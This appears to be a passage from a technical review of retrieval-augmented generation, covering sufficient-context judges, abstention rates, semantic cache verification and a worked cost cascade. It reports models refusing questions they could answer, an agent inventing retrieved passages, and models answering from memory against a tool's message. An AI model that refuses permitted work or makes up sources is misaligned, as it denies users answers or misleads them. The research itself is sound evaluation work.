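*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines what a judge should look for. Context is sufficient for a question if and only if at least one answer to the question is plausible given the information in that context. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a 404 error means the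 server can't find a page is on the right subject but insufficient.

The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it to a live question. For the same reason, a passage with a false answer can be sufficient, and planted text that passes a similarity threshold can pass this check too. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not supply missing links. If the passages support several answers, they must show how to choose between them. The two passages that give 7 kg and 8 kg for cotton are insufficient unless the retrieved text shows which figure applies.

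Joren and colleagues tested automatic raters against human labels for 115 question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label for 93.0% of pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 96%. Without the example, agreement fell to 87.0%. FLAMe, a smaller model, reached 87.8%, and an entailment model reached 82.6%, even though it also received the reference answer, which a live system wouldn't have. Of the contexts the entailment model accepted, 94% were sufficient, but it missed 27% of the sufficient ones, partly because a context can support a plausible answer other than the reference.

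The table shows how five language models answered the questions in this set, as percentages of the questions with sufficient and insufficient context.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
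| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

All five models gave wrong answers far too often when the context was insufficient. A perfect sufficiency check would prevent those errors but not the ones in the fourth column, where the model answered wrongly even though the passages contained the answer.

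Retrieved text can also make a model less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages but on only 18.6% with them. These figures apparently come from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the first figure seems to cover all questions and the second only those with insufficient context.

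On three larger benchmarks, with labels from the automatic rater, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Sometimes a passage supplied the one fact the model lacked, and sometimes the rater was wrong. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers, which matters if it is allowed to answer from training.

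Joren and colleagues combined two signals in a logistic regression: FLAMe's yes-or-no sufficiency label and the language model's estimate of its chance of being right. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised the proportion of its answers that were correct by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of questions. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. The study doesn't compare the label with retrieval scores, so it doesn't show how much reading the passages adds to a good distance signal.

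Training the model to abstain was less successful. After training on data in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers, Mistral 7B abstained on at most 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%.

### Tests with newer models

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave the Google prompt to a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Their test pairs a case where the passages are sufficient to answer the question with a closely related case where they aren't. To create the insufficient case, they replaced or deleted a needed passage, or kept the passages and changed the question to one that those passages don't answer. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the sufficient case higher, with ties counting as half.

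GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784 over six datasets, with scores ranging from 0.676 on invented news stories with a fact removed to 0.864 on questions about recent Wikipedia text. With yes-or-no verdicts, this score equals balanced accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, so it can fairly be compared with the 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose test set was nearly balanced. GPT-6 Luna is newer and unlikely to be a worse judge, so its lower score probably reflects a harder test.

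A checker's score can depend heavily on which unanswerable questions are used to test it. On the dataset SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. A checker that scores well on unrelated questions may therefore add nothing to a distance threshold.

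Chen and colleagues also built a small local checker, RINSE. It combines a measure of whether the passages cover each part of the question, a search for text that looks like an answer, and the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that reads the passages together. Its average score was 0.837, and it took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question. On real search results, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Luna (0.813 against 0.800).

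RINSE was less impressive as a gate. It was tested in front of 12 language models of up to 32 billion parameters, all already instructed to reply "unanswerable" when the answer was missing. Adding the gate lowered the share of insufficient cases that got an answer from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also lowered the share of sufficient cases that got one from 86.1% to 78.3%.

Larger models can abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions although it had enough information. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) tested GPT-5 on puzzles about family relationships. GPT-5 abstained on 32.3% of the unambiguous, solvable puzzles when it reasoned first and on 17.3% when it didn't. Off-topic passages are much easier to reject. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from its passages abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages.

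A yes-or-no verdict is also too coarse for some questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the passages answer only in part. If a user asks how long the wool programme takes and how loud it is, and the passages cover only the time, the system should give the time and decline to give the noise level. The Google definition also counts passages as insufficient if they only narrow down the answer, a case that *CLADE* studies.

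### Verifying cached answers before reuse

Semantic caches provide a direct test of whether reading a stored answer works better than relying on a similarity threshold. The cache that Xin and Abouelseoud studied reuses a stored answer immediately if the similarity is at least 0.97. If the similarity is between a lower cut-off and 0.97, a verifier reads the new question with the stored answer and decides whether the answer fits. Below the lower cut-off, the system calls the language model. Xin and Abouelseoud compared this design with a single threshold at the same error rate.

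A perfect verifier would let the cache answer up to 20.6 percentage points more of the chat prompts and 27.9 points more of the search queries. An off-the-shelf cross-encoder added only 0.9 to 3.1 points on the chat prompts. On the search queries, it did worse than the single threshold at five of six settings and tied at the sixth. Among the borderline search queries, the 5% of matches that the cross-encoder rated highest were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the 5% with the highest similarity. Two larger rerankers did no better, with AUROCs within 0.03 of the cross-encoder's.

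Fine-tuning the cross-encoder on labelled matches from earlier in the same data raised its AUROC on later matches from 0.72 to 0.88 for chat prompts and from 0.60 to 0.71 for search queries. It then beat the single threshold at all 18 settings tested on three datasets, by at most 6.9 points. On the search queries, fine-tuning with 500 labelled examples made the cross-encoder worse, and 1,000 improved it slightly. Labelled examples from the target dataset also helped GeneralQPP, which outperformed a language-model judge without reading the passages.

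Fine-tuning can fail when traffic changes. It lowered the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.678 on three and a half years of customer messages to a telecom company. Xin and Abouelseoud attribute this to a rise in the share of reusable matches, from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% later. But AUROC doesn't depend on that share, so the matches must have changed in other ways too, or the training data were inadequate. At 1.0%, the training data held only about 26 reusable examples. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the change, and it detected no change for a retailer whose traffic was stable.

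Noisy labels are a smaller problem for training than for measuring errors. When Xin and Abouelseoud randomly flipped training labels, fine-tuning still helped with up to about 30% flipped but did harm at 40%. Separately, one annotator reviewed 75 very similar matches that the benchmarks counted as errors but a language model had labeled as the same question. The annotator judged 66 of the stored answers reusable. The published error rates are therefore too high, although comparisons at equal error barely change. Xin runs a commercial verification service based on these methods.

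Each check took about 33 milliseconds. Krites, a design from Apple described in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this delay by checking in the background. Its cache includes a set of carefully vetted answers. If a question falls just short of the threshold for one of them, the user gets the usual reply while a language model judges the match. If the model approves the match, later users who ask that question get the vetted answer.

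In simulations, Krites raised the share of requests served with vetted answers from 8.2% to 19.4% for chat prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for search queries. These gains assume a judge that always agrees with the benchmark's labels. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. A background check is less useful in a system that refuses, because the first user has already left without an answer.

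### A cascade for 1,000 queries

A system can save money by using distance to decide which queries need a checker. Suppose the washing-machine manufacturer's system receives 1,000 queries and treats them as follows:

1. The first search gives 220 queries a top score below 0.55. The system repeats the search more widely for these, which lifts 20 of them into the middle band, and refuses the other 200.
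2. A checker reads the passages for the 400 queries that now score between 0.55 and 0.80. The system answers if the checker accepts them and refuses otherwise.
3. The system answers the 400 queries above 0.80 immediately and checks a random 10% of them afterwards.

Assume the passages contain the answer for 10 of the 200 far queries, 280 of the 400 in the middle and 380 of the 400 close ones. The language model answers correctly if the passages contain the answer and wrongly otherwise. The checker accepts 90% of the contexts that contain the answer and 20% of those that don't. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and a refusal has a penalty of 0.2. The table compares the cascade with three other policies, all applied after the same 220 wider searches.

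| Policy | Checker calls | Answers given | Wrong answers | Answerable queries refused | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer above 0.80 only | 0 | 400 | 20 | 290 | 140.0 |
| Answer everything above 0.55 | 0 | 800 | 140 | 10 | 180.0 |
| Cascade | 440 | 676 | 44 | 38 | 108.8 |
| Cascade, checking every close match first | 800 | 622 | 28 | 76 | 103.6 |

In the middle band, the checker accepts 252 answerable queries and 24 unanswerable ones, and refuses the other 124. The total penalty is 48.8, compared with 80 for refusing every query in the band. The checker therefore reduces the penalty by an average of 0.078 per query, so it is worth using there if the penalty assigned to each call is less than 7.8% of the penalty for a wrong answer.

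Checking every close match would prevent 16 of the 20 wrong answers in that band, but it would also block 38 right ones. The net benefit is only 5.2, or 0.013 per check, which may justify running a fast local checker but not a large language model.

The result depends heavily on the checker's quality. If a share π of a band is answerable, and the checker accepts a share a of sufficient contexts and b of insufficient ones, an accepted query has a chance of

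πa / [πa + (1 − π)b]

of getting a right answer. In the middle band this is 91%. With a weaker checker that accepts 60% of insufficient contexts, it falls to 78%, below the 80% that Chow's rule requires here. The system would then do better to refuse the whole band than to trust the checker.

Checking close matches shows whether high-scoring passages lack the answer. Of the 40 queries in the sample, about two lack an answer, but the checker rejects about five because it also rejects some passages that are sufficient to answer the query. A person should read the rejected cases and a few accepted ones. If many users start asking about the Model 400, the share of close matches without an answer will rise, and the system may need to check every close match before answering.

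### Searching again before refusing

When the checker rejects the retrieved passages, a system can rewrite the query and search again instead of refusing. This helps if the first search missed the right passage, but it also gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If the corpus lacks the answer and the checker wrongly accepts 20% of insufficient contexts, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in three independent attempts is 49%. Real attempts often return similar passages, so the true figure is probably lower.

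Xin and Abouelseoud measured a simple version of this trade-off by letting the verifier check the second-nearest stored answer after it rejected the nearest. With the off-the-shelf verifier, the cache answered 0.8 percentage points more of the chat prompts on average, with no significant increase in errors. On search queries, it answered 1.2 points more, but errors rose significantly at 19 of 36 settings.

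According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers of agents that search several times per question mostly train them with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for anything else. Abstaining then earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good. This sets c to 1 in Chow's rule. For unanswerable questions, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does not count a model as abstaining if it keeps searching without questioning the user's query.

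Chandradevan and colleagues tested a search tool that returns a message when the index has no answer. Across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstention more than tripled on average, and made-up answers fell by 84%. Accuracy on answerable questions and the number of searches did not change, so the improvement came from the message and not from extra searching. Search-R1, an agent trained to search, invented retrieved passages instead, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory.

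The wording of the message mattered too. A direct instruction worked best, and an explanation came second. An empty list, like the one LangChain's filter can return, did about as well as a bare refusal code, and a mild warning had no useful effect. The tool still has to detect that the answer is missing, and the predictor that Chandradevan and colleagues built from BM25 scores usually failed to do this.

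These experiments don't show that searching again makes agents better at abstaining. To test that, a developer could run the same agent and checker on answerable and unanswerable questions, with one search and with several, and compare wrong answers and needless refusals.
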